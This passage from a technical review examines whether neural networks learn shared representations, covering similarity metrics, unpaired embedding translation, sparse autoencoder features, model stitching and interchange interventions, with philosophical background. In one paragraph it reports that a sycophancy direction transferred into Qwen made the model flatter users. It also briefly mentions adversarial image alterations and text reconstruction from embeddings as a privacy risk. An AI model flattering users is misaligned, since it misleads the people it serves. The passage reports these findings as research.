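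A few extreme values can have an even larger effect by dominating the distances. Huh and colleagues limited such values before comparing models. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with BLOOMZ, a family of language models, using their middle layers and correcting for chance. With the limit, larger language models were more similar to image models, and the correlation between size and similarity was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. Without the limit, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Limiting extreme values is a reasonable precaution, but the trend is not very secure if it reverses without the limit.

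### Correcting for chance

The most influential correction comes from Gröger and colleagues, in a study led by the Swiss university EPFL. Maria Brbić, one of the researchers, recalls in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they began by asking why two independent, untrained models should score above zero.

Their method, null calibration, shuffles the items in one model so that pictures no longer go with their captions, then calculates the similarity score again. Repeating this, for instance 200 times, shows which scores can arise by chance. They set a threshold τ near the top 5% of these scores and convert the real score s into

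(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below the threshold. A real score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is the best across all layers, each shuffle also has to search all the layers and keep its best score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 when it was measured by how well a rotation fits. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours. They found the same pattern for video and text, and concluded that models converge locally but not globally.

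The local result is the more secure of the two. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much weaker than before, but they aren't zero, and Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend. When the items are shuffled, the best score tends to come from the layers whose vectors vary in the most directions, because chance agreement is highest there. The best real score may come from layers where chance agreement is much lower. The method can therefore subtract too much, and more so for larger models. They recalculated the correlation between model size and CKA in four families of language models:

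| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues used a fixed middle or final layer instead of the best one, the trend kept its direction in all four families after calibration. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so their trends could easily be due to chance. But whether the global trend disappears depends on a choice of method, and global convergence between models is still an open question.

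*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the EPFL study changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers therefore compared the models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Larger models shared more of these links even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the researchers required the links' lengths to match more closely. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between items at every scale, but much less on distances.

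The evidence for the global half of that conclusion is fairly weak. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The other links matched more often than they would by chance, but showed no clear trend with model size.

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, even a picture's "local" neighbors may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues think that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap.

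### Translating when only neighbourhoods match

If a city map is printed on rubber and stretched unevenly, every street corner still has the same corners around it, but the map no longer fits over the original, however we turn it. Similarly, if two models shared only neighbourhoods, a rotation would translate badly between them. A flexible translator with many matched examples could still do well, because it could learn a different adjustment for each region. Translating without matched examples would be much harder, since vec2vec's distance loss and mini-vec2vec's table of cluster similarities both rely on distances.

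This fits the poor results of unpaired translation between images and text. But the EPFL study compared language models only with models of images and video. mini-vec2vec translates well between text models using maps that are close to rotations, and rotations preserve distances, so the distances between texts must be fairly similar in those models.

Retrieval on new texts also avoids much of the inflation that affects CKA. The chance of guessing the right text is 1 in 8,192 however wide the models are, and a translator that had only memorised its training examples would do no better than guessing on new ones.

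Successful translation can hide differences between models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted linear maps from 20 image models to millions of human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial judgements, and fitted all 20 models to those. The generating model was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. Avitan and Golan attribute the mistakes mainly to how the maps changed the distances within each model's space. The judgements were noisy, as human ones are, so this was a harder test than translation between two sets of exact vectors. But a good fit after stretching is weak evidence of how similar the original spaces were.

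### Controls

To attribute translation to shared concepts or shared data, researchers need to exclude several simpler explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated starting weights | Inherited coordinates | vec2vec and mini-vec2vec succeed between text models with different base networks |
| Untrained networks | Similarities that the architecture preserves | Near zero in the study of 44 models, but Jha and colleagues report no such test |
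| Shuffled pairings | Chance agreement in the score | Shared neighbourhoods survive in the study by Gröger and colleagues |
| Scrambled training text | Similarities unrelated to patterns in the data | Jha and colleagues report no such test |
| Different objectives | Shapes imposed by the loss | Two contrastive losses gave different neighbours in the image networks of Shi and colleagues |

Shuffling the pairings shows whether a score for two finished models is above chance, but not why, so it can't replace scrambling the training text. To do that, researchers could train two models on text in which every word is drawn at random according to its frequency. This would remove all patterns of co-occurrence while keeping the architecture, objective and vocabulary the same. If a translator between those models still picked out the right passages, neither shared concepts nor shared patterns of co-occurrence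 could be the reason.

Translation between models with different training objectives has also not been fully tested. vec2vec had mixed results with CLIP, but CLIP is a contrastive model too. A better test would be unpaired translation between two models with the same architecture and training text, one contrastive and the other trained only to predict the next word. Word translation without a dictionary failed in a similar test, when Søgaard and colleagues changed the training algorithm for one language.

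### Biases that good learners need

Models may have the same concepts even if a shared bias explains part of their agreement. No finite set of examples determines how a learner should handle new examples, so every learner must favour some solutions over others. If all good learners must favour the same kind of solution, such as simple ones, that shared bias could help explain why they arrive at the same abstractions. This is compatible with the hypothesis that abstractions converge across a wide range of learners.

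The argument works only for biases that help a model learn. One way to identify such a bias is to remove it and check whether performance falls along with agreement. Weight decay in the linear autoencoder fails this test, since autoencoders without it can rebuild their training data at least as well, but distances differ from one autoencoder to another. BERT's inherited coordinates also fail, since GTR and Granite are good embedding models without them.

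## Whether matching points means matching concepts

Two models can agree on every text in a test and still disagree about texts nobody has tried, because no finite set of examples determines how a learner will handle new ones. A retrieval test only measures whether translation finds the right vector for each text in a sample. To match on a concept, the models would have to draw the same boundary through all possible items, including those that don't exist yet.

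### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

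Two models could differ in the same way. Let c be 1 for a green thing and −1 for a blue one, and let s be 1 for things first examined before 2030 and −1 for the rest. Model A stores c, and Model B stores c × s. Every object in a test set collected before 2030 has s = 1, so the two models store identical numbers and a translator that copies them makes no errors. The same translator is wrong about every object first examined in 2030 or later.

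Testing on new texts, as Jha and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem if the new texts resemble the old ones. Suppose every boat in a picture collection is on water. One image model might learn to recognize boats, and another to recognize boats on water. They would agree on every picture in the collection but disagree on a picture of a boat on a trailer.

"Grue" seems contrived because we define it using "green", "blue" and a date. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would instead need a date to define "green". His solution was to trust words that have long been used in predictions. The biases of a neural network's architecture and training play a similar role. Two networks with the same biases will probably extend "green" in the same way, but only a test outside the familiar range can confirm that.

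### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine raised a related doubt about translation between people. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its current stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which word means "same". With a suitable choice, any of the three translations can fit the speaker's answers. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

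In an example from the philosophers Fodor and Lepore, "John" refers to Mary, "Mary" refers to John, and "loves" means "is loved by". The sentence "John loves Mary" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, although all three words have changed their meaning. Each text embedding represents a whole passage, so two models could match on passages and still differ in the concepts they use to represent them.

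Unpaired translation answers part of Quine's doubt. Quine's linguist and the speaker can both see the rabbit, whereas vec2vec has no shared examples and still finds the right passage. For whole passages, the geometry evidently leaves almost no alternative translations. But it can't distinguish rabbits from attached rabbit parts, because a passage about one is also about the other, so both readings fit the same vector.

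Relations between concepts carry a lot of information about which concept is which. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Aho and colleagues gave a program some matched words and pictures, then asked it to pair two new words with two new pictures using only how similar the new items were to the known ones. The program was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a 2025 experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that used no known pairs. With only ten classes, the researchers could check every possible pairing of class names with groups of pictures, and the best-fitting one was sometimes entirely correct.

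### Meaning as position

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland defended the theory that a state of a neural network gets its meaning from its position among the network's other states. On this theory, a state means "dog" partly because it is close to the state for "wolf" and far from the one for "lightbulb", so matching positions would be enough for matching concepts. Ramidi and Scharp say much the same about embeddings, arguing that a vector carries meaning only through its relations to other vectors.

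Fodor and Lepore attacked this theory in 1992. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) explains their objection. Two people's concepts can have the same position only if they lie in the same space. To know that the spaces are the same, we apparently need to know that their axes mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Laakso and Cottrell replied that nobody needs to identify the axes. They proposed giving two networks the same inputs, measuring the distance between each pair of internal states within each network, and correlating the two lists of distances. If the distances agree, the states represent the same things, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

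To test this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the light measurements in four different formats, which they compared to species with different senses. For networks with the same format but different random starting weights, the distances correlated above 0.87. The correlations between networks trained on three of the formats were all above 0.8. This result is less striking because two of those formats were already almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. All the networks also learned to give the same five colour labels.

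Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version of their argument in 2000. Their method requires the researcher to know which input produced each state, so a critic could object that the researcher has already matched the two spaces by hand. Unpaired translation doesn't have this weakness. If an algorithm receives two unlabelled clouds of points and still finds the right passage, it has matched them without any information about what the axes or points mean. This is a strong answer to the 1992 objection.

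In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. A translated vector that landed between "dead" and "comatose" would probably do well in most retrieval tests, but a doctor would need to know which of the two words the original text used.

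Fodor and Lepore also argued from what philosophers call collateral information, the other things a person knows. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* describes this as a problem about individuals with very different histories. A vet and a child who has met one dog presumably share the concept of a dog, but the vet's other knowledge would put it in a different place in the vet's state space than in the child's. So a difference in distances doesn't prove that the concepts differ either. Image and text models might share many concepts even though the distances between vectors differ from one model to the other.

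### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be given any structure if you can choose the relation between its members.

If we give one spoon each to a grandmother, a mother and a daughter, we can say that one spoon "begets" another whenever the first spoon's owner is the mother of the second spoon's owner. The spoons then have the structure of the family. But we learn only that there are three spoons, since any three objects would have worked.

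The objection mostly fails against the claim that two *models* share structure, because researchers choose the relation, the cosine between vectors, in advance. Model B's cosines may not match Model A's, and for image and text models they often don't. But the objection does apply if the translator is too flexible. A function that can send any point anywhere can match any two lists of the same length perfectly, so it matters that the map is simple and that the test uses new texts.

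Newman's objection is much stronger against the claim that the shared structure is the structure of the *world*. To defend a shared ontology, we would have to name a relation in the world and check that the distances between points follow it, as one can with a robot's position on a floor plan. If "river" and "stream" have a cosine of 0.8 in both models, "similarity" doesn't name such a relation unless we specify how rivers and streams are similar. "How often people mention them together" is specific enough, but then the models share statistics about what people write.

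Similarly, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that using distances to compare brains with image networks can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about how the two systems work.

### Finding the disease in a medical record

One way to test for concepts is to check whether a translated vector is close to the right label. Jha and colleagues did this with hospital records, each tagged with some of 2,673 disease descriptions. They translated each record's vector, embedded all the descriptions with the target model, and found the ten descriptions closest to the translation. A record counted as a success if at least one of the ten was correct. For tweets, which had 19 possible topics, the closest topic had to be correct.

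In the table, "untranslated" means comparing the source model's vector directly with the target model's labels. "Native" means using a single model to embed both the texts and the labels.

| Texts and models | vec2vec | Untranslated | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, GTE to Stella | 68% | 83% | 96–100% |
| Records, Stella to GTE | 90% | 98% | 96–100% |
| Records, four other directions within the BERT family | 36–47% | 40–66% | 96–100% |
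| Records, 14 directions between different base networks | 9–36% | 3–20% | 76–100% |
| Tweets, all 20 directions | 24–38% | 4–36% | 24–34% |

When translating from GTE to Stella, vec2vec retrieved the right medical record every time. But the translated vectors were close to a correct disease for only 68% of records, a worse result than with the untranslated vectors. Translation made diseases harder to find in all six directions within the BERT family. Between different base networks, translated vectors beat untranslated ones in 12 of 14 directions but still did far worse than native vectors.

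Better retrieval can also come with worse labelling. Translation from Granite to GTR ranked the right record first 60% of the time, but placed only 19% of records near a correct disease. From Granite to GTE, the figures were 8% and 36%.

A translator that finds the right record every time may still match records to the wrong diseases because it shifts all the records in the same wrong direction. Suppose the translated vector is v + e, where v is the correct vector and e is the shared error. The score for a candidate with vector u is then v·u + e·u. Hospital records resemble one another, so e·u is about the same for every candidate record and their order hardly changes. Disease names are less alike, so e·u can vary enough to change their order. If a record should score 0.50 with "pneumonia" and 0.45 with "asthma", an error that adds 0.10 to "asthma" and nothing to "pneumonia" will put the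 wrong disease ahead, and because the error is shared, the same mistake would recur across many records.

If this is what happened, the translator is at fault, and the two models may still share the concepts. The native results show that GTE and Stella both place most records near a correct disease. But the result also shows that a translation can allow perfect retrieval and still lose much of what a concept-level test measures.

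vec2vec did better on the tweets. Its translations beat the untranslated vectors in all 20 directions and matched or beat the target model's native vectors in 15, which is good evidence that translation preserves broad topics. But the native vectors set a fairly low standard, since they gave a correct topic for only about a quarter to a third of the tweets.

Jha and colleagues also argue from diseases that don't appear in vec2vec's training data, such as "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition. They say the translation preserved the term's meaning, and they take this as evidence that vec2vec's middle space is universal. It is certainly evidence that the translator didn't memorise a list of concepts. But the embedding models themselves may well have seen the term, or at least its parts, and a nearly linear translator handles new combinations of familiar directions automatically. If it can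 translate texts about teeth and texts about inflammation, it should do reasonably well on a text about an inflamed tooth socket. The argument would be stronger for a concept unrelated to anything in the training texts.

Their last test measures how much of a text's content survives translation. They used an existing program to reconstruct texts from translated vectors, then asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o found leaks for 80% of emails and 67% of tweets, with 50 of each in the test. One email, which listed trades for someone named John, was reconstructed as a remark about future transactions and a "John G". A name and a general subject are enough to count as a leak, so the test is useful for judging privacy risks but doesn't show whether the models share concepts.

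### Looking for the same feature in two models

Researchers can also search for individual concepts inside language models with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Bangachev and colleagues used. It learns a list of features, called a dictionary, and ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as percentages or nationalities. If two models have the same concepts, each feature in one dictionary should have a counterpart in the other.

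A missing counterpart may be caused by the dictionary, however. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. Many of the unmatched features also had clear meanings, so each dictionary lacked concepts that the other contained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's space and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

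In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four small language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They trained a separate dictionary for each model and matched each feature to the one in another model whose activity on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. Only 35% of features had a match with a correlation above 0.5. The median correlation was about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two dictionaries trained on the same model. Because even dictionaries trained on the same model don't match perfectly, some of the mismatch comes from the method, but some probably comes from real differences between the models.

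They then trained a single dictionary for all four models. In this dictionary, 86% of the features had a typical correlation above 0.5 across the models, and it accounted for almost as much of the variation in the models' vectors as separate dictionaries did (80% against 83%). The training favors shared features, since each model's features also have to help reconstruct the other models' vectors. Still, the drop of only three percentage points means that one set of features can describe all four models quite well.

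This is like the two navigators whose grids point in different directions. Training a separate dictionary for each model gives different axes for spaces that have a lot in common, while training one dictionary on all the models gives axes that suit every model. Neither result shows which axes, if any, are basic to a model.

Two other studies used joint dictionaries. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converted several models' vectors into a common space and then trained one dictionary there. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. The table gives the share of features without a counterpart.

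| Study | Comparison | What counts as a counterpart | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B | Nearly the same direction | 70% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M | Nearly the same direction | 58% |
| Ognev and colleagues | Separate dictionaries for four models | Correlation above 0.5 | 65% |
| Ognev and colleagues | One dictionary for four models | Correlation above 0.5 | 14% |
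| *One Adapter Pair per Model* | One dictionary, two models at a time | Active in both models on the same input | About 8 of 32 active features |
| *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* | One dictionary for two models | Similar weight in both models | 18% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the criteria differ. The last one also depends on arbitrary cutoffs, since there was no clear gap between shared and unshared features. According to the paper, the standard training method overestimates sharing when two models are very different.

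The shared features seem to carry most of the content. In the study by Ognev and colleagues, each model used 128 features to describe a word in context. On average, 59 of these were the same across all four models, compared with about three expected by chance. Those 59 alone accounted for about 73% of the variation in the models' vectors, while all 128 accounted for 80%.

Showing that the shared features have the same meanings is harder. Ognev and colleagues had a program write one description for each shared feature, and only 17% of the descriptions were clear enough for at least one model. Those that passed usually fitted the other models well too. They also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier studies had reported in language models. Most candidates failed the checks, but six features passed in all four models, including one for each end of a positive-to-negative scale.

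Selecting the best features can make the agreement look more general than it is. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched features between models. They then removed features that responded mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, along with pairs whose most activating words didn't overlap. The remaining features were arranged in similar ways across models. This is good evidence about how shared concepts relate to one another, but it doesn't show how many concepts are shared.

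### Which concepts fail to transfer

The features that lack a counterpart in the other model may not be a random sample. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a linear map to move features from one language model to another. It distinguished structural features, which stayed active across different versions of a prompt, from semantic features, which did not. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The paper suggests that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while their structural features stay similar to those of smaller models.

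Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for concepts that only one of two models has. They built a dictionary with one section for features shared by Llama and Qwen and a separate section for features specific to each model. In Qwen's section they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and in Llama's they found one for American exceptionalism. They set the size of each model's own section at 5% of the dictionary in advance, so that figure doesn't estimate how much the models differ.

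To check the exclusive features, the researchers trained a linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each feature's direction, and strengthened that direction in both models. For many of these features, an AI judge rated the two models' resulting texts as completely different. The method for identifying exclusive features may have misclassified some of them, since it produced false positives on artificial data with known answers. But the result suggests that a linear translator can work well overall and still miss politically important concepts. Other concepts did carry over. For example, when the researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama and translated it into Qwen through the shared features, it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

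### When agreement breaks under optimisation

Features that are active on the same ordinary texts could still have different boundaries elsewhere, as with "green" and "grue". For example, a standard image classifier labels most natural photographs as a person would. But a program can find a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier label an apple as a toaster, while a person sees the same apple with some faint noise. The classifier's boundary around "apple" is therefore very different from the person's.

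Two networks can share a boundary between categories that people don't recognise, so they may agree with each other even when people disagree with both. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that an image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different pictures.

The boundary also depends on how the network receives the image. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave classifiers several versions of each image at different resolutions, so that an alteration had to work at every scale. The alterations that still succeeded made much more sense to people. The search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and keeping the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. Other researchers later broke much of this defence with stronger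 attacks, so the classifiers' concepts were probably still fairly different from human ones. But the change in the alterations suggests that photographs alone don't determine which concept a network learns. This fits the view that concepts converge only among learners under similar pressures.

A similar search would be a harder test for translators between text models. Researchers could optimise a passage so that its translated vector lands as far as possible from the target model's own vector, instead of sampling more passages from Wikipedia. If the two vectors were still close in the worst cases, that would be much better evidence of shared boundaries than another perfect retrieval score. Any passages whose vectors were far apart would show where the two models' concepts differ.

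## Whether matching concepts play the same causal role

Two networks can have identical internal states for every input and still use those states differently. Suppose two small networks each have a middle layer with two numbers, a and b, and that a equals b for every input in the data. Both networks have the state (3, 3) for one input and (5, 5) for another. The later layers output a in the first network and b in the second.

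These networks would pass every test described so far. The identity map, which leaves each vector unchanged, translates perfectly between them, so retrieval is perfect, all distances match, and a decoder fitted to one network works on the other. If we feed the first network's state into the later layers of the second, the hybrid also gives the right answer.

If we change only a, so that (3, 3) becomes (5, 3), the first network's output goes from 3 to 5, but the second's stays at 3. So a determines the output in the first network and is an unused copy in the second.

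A translator that preserved these roles would swap the two numbers, turning (5, 3) into (3, 5), and the second network would output 5, as the first does. But a equals b in ordinary data, so swapping them changes nothing, and no amount of that data can show whether the swap or the identity map is right.

The difference matters when a and b take different values. In the earlier picture collection, every boat was on water. If a records the boat and b records the water, both networks will have the same state for a boat on a trailer, but only the first will label it a boat. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to control a model by editing its internal state.

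### Stitching

The hybrid above is an example of stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015. A researcher connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small map T, and trains only T. If f is the sender's early part and g is the receiver's late part, the hybrid's output for an input x is g(T(f(x))). T is usually a linear map plus a constant, so that it can't do much computing of its own. If the hybrid performs about as well as the receiver did alone, researchers call the two networks functionally similar.

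Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compare two ways of training T. Task loss matching makes the hybrid's answers as accurate as possible:

minimise the average of L(g(T(f(x))), y)

where y is the correct label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Direct matching ignores the labels and brings the translated state close to the receiver's own:

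minimise the average of ‖T(f(x)) − r(x)‖

where r(x) is the state that the receiver's own early layers produce for x. This is paired translation again, except that T can stretch the space as well as rotate it.

Networks with similar geometry should be easier to stitch. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. Inferring that two networks are similar because stitching them works is much less safe.

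### Why a working hybrid can mislead

In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak stitched together networks that had learned the same task under different settings, with little loss of accuracy. But they connected only layers at the same depth.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected every block of 16 small image classifiers to every block of the others. They found that a sender's layer could stand in for nearly any receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even a much earlier one. They had expected each layer to work with only one or two counterparts at about the same depth. They proposed two explanations, which their measurements couldn't distinguish: late layers might keep far more detail about the image than people had assumed, or T might be producing an unnatural state that happens to trigger the right label.

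Balogh and Jelasity found good evidence for the second reason. As a basic check, they tested whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. They also tested whether each layer's best match in a second network, trained from different starting weights, was the layer at the same position. The table shows how often each method passed, for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-Ti).

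| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by the hybrid's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task loss matching started from the direct-matching solution, which always passes the first check, so training on the labels must have moved T away from a good map. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to distinguish the receiver's own states from the ones T produced. After task loss matching, the detectors separated them almost completely for most pairs of layers. The hybrids were accurate even though T was giving the receiver states unlike its own.

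Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew had learned different things. One network classified pictures of digits by background colour, and another by the digit's shape. When colour and shape both indicated the right answer, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might have been passing on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits and stitched a network that had only seen plain colours into one trained on grey digits. The hybrid sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. They then replaced the sender with clusters of random numbers, one per class, and trained T to feed these into a network that classifies photographs. Accuracy was under 5% at the first two stitching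 points and between 97% and 100% at the four later ones. The network itself scores 76% on real photographs.

These hybrids work because a good classifier gathers the members of each class into a tight cluster. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as no centre is a weighted sum of the others. T can therefore send "red" to the receiver's cluster for "zero", and the receiver's later layers then classify it as "zero". Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled zeros as ones, ones as twos and so on.

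Retrieval of individual texts is less open to this objection. A linear map between 768-dimensional spaces can't place 8,192 new passages at arbitrary points, so a translator that finds the right one each time has matched much more than a few clusters. But retrieval doesn't involve the target model's later layers.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity think task loss matching can provide evidence that two networks are dissimilar, because it optimizes the map for the hybrid's performance on the task. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good map. Their objection is reasonable, since their own failures with random clusters came after a short training run with no tuning.

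### Checking what the sender ignores

Standard stitching doesn't test whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) add such a test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's state at the stitching point is almost the same as for the real image. The receiver may still respond differently to the two. They then train T on the altered noise, using the receiver's own response to that noise as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary images.

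If both networks rely on the same cues, the altered noise contains them, so the receiver responds to it much as it would to the real image, and T learns a normal translation. If the receiver relies on a cue that the sender doesn't use, the altered noise lacks that cue, so T learns from the wrong targets and the hybrid fails on ordinary images.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one image classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network trained with a different objective, and a network trained on pictures in which coloured pixels revealed the class. With standard stitching, all four appeared very similar to the receiver in the deeper layers. With the new test, agreement dropped more sharply the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's, falling to chance for the network that relied on coloured pixels. The new test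 also showed differences between ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial changes, which Balogh and Jelasity had judged functionally similar.

This is a clear improvement, though so far only for image classifiers. It would still miss the difference between the two networks with the state (a, b). Any two inputs that give the first network the same a and b also give the second network the same a and b, so the early layers of both networks ignore the same things. The networks differ in what their later layers use, and to find that out we have to change part of the state and leave the rest alone.

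### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the values that part has for another input, the source. The rest of the network then runs as usual. A hypothesis about how the network works predicts the resulting output, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which that prediction is right.

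Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. Its middle layer is

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

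The network never makes a mistake, but swapping a value between two inputs shows that h₁ and h₂ do not store p and q respectively. Let the base have p false and q true, which gives the state (h₁, h₂) = (−0.34, 0.94). Let the source have both true, which gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ stored p, copying the source's h₁ into the base would make p true, and the network should answer "true". But the new state is (0.60, 0.94), the sum is only 1.54, and the network answers "false".

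The layer does store p and q, but rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first number and rotate the state again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". All the other swaps work too. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations automatically by adjusting them until the swaps have the predicted effects.

Swaps can therefore reveal what geometry can't. For the two navigators whose grids pointed in different directions, swapping one number at a time could show which directions each treated as basic, because swaps produce the predicted results only along some directions.

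### Swapping between two networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to swaps between networks, without requiring a detailed hypothesis about how either one works. Each network gets its own rotation, written Q with the network's letter. The aim is for the first few numbers of the rotated state to hold everything that affects behaviour. A mask D keeps those numbers and sets the others to zero. To put network A's information into network B, the method computes

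h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

Here h_A and h_B are the two networks' states, and I is the identity matrix. The formula rotates both states, keeps the part of B's state that shouldn't matter, replaces the rest with A's, and converts the result back to B's coordinates. B then runs from this new state, and the swap succeeds if B behaves as A would have.

Training adjusts both rotations using swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two inputs of the same network. The swaps within a network push its rotation to separate what the network uses from what it doesn't. The reported accuracy is for the worst direction, so success in only one direction doesn't count.

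Model Alignment Search is stricter than stitching, which replaces the receiver's whole state and can draw on information that the sender has but never uses. In one of Grant's comparisons, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map restricted to two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four.

Even so, the two networks with the state (a, b) could pass. One perfect solution leaves the first network's state as it is, swaps the two numbers in the second, and exchanges only the first number of each result, which correctly pairs the first network's a with the second network's b. Another perfect solution rotates both states by 45 degrees, so that the first number is (a + b)/√2 in each network. On ordinary data, exchanging that number changes a and b together, such as from (3, 3) to (5, 5), and both networks give the expected output. With this solution, the method would treat the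 same direction as causal in both networks and miss the difference between them. Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee that the exchanged part leaves out everything irrelevant. As long as a equals b in all the data, only an edit that makes them differ can show which one each network uses.

### Counting in different ways

Grant tested the method mainly on counting. In the basic task, a network receives between 1 and 20 items and then a signal, and must then produce the same number of responses and stop. In a second task, the number of responses must be the remainder after dividing the count by four, and in a third it must be the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate.

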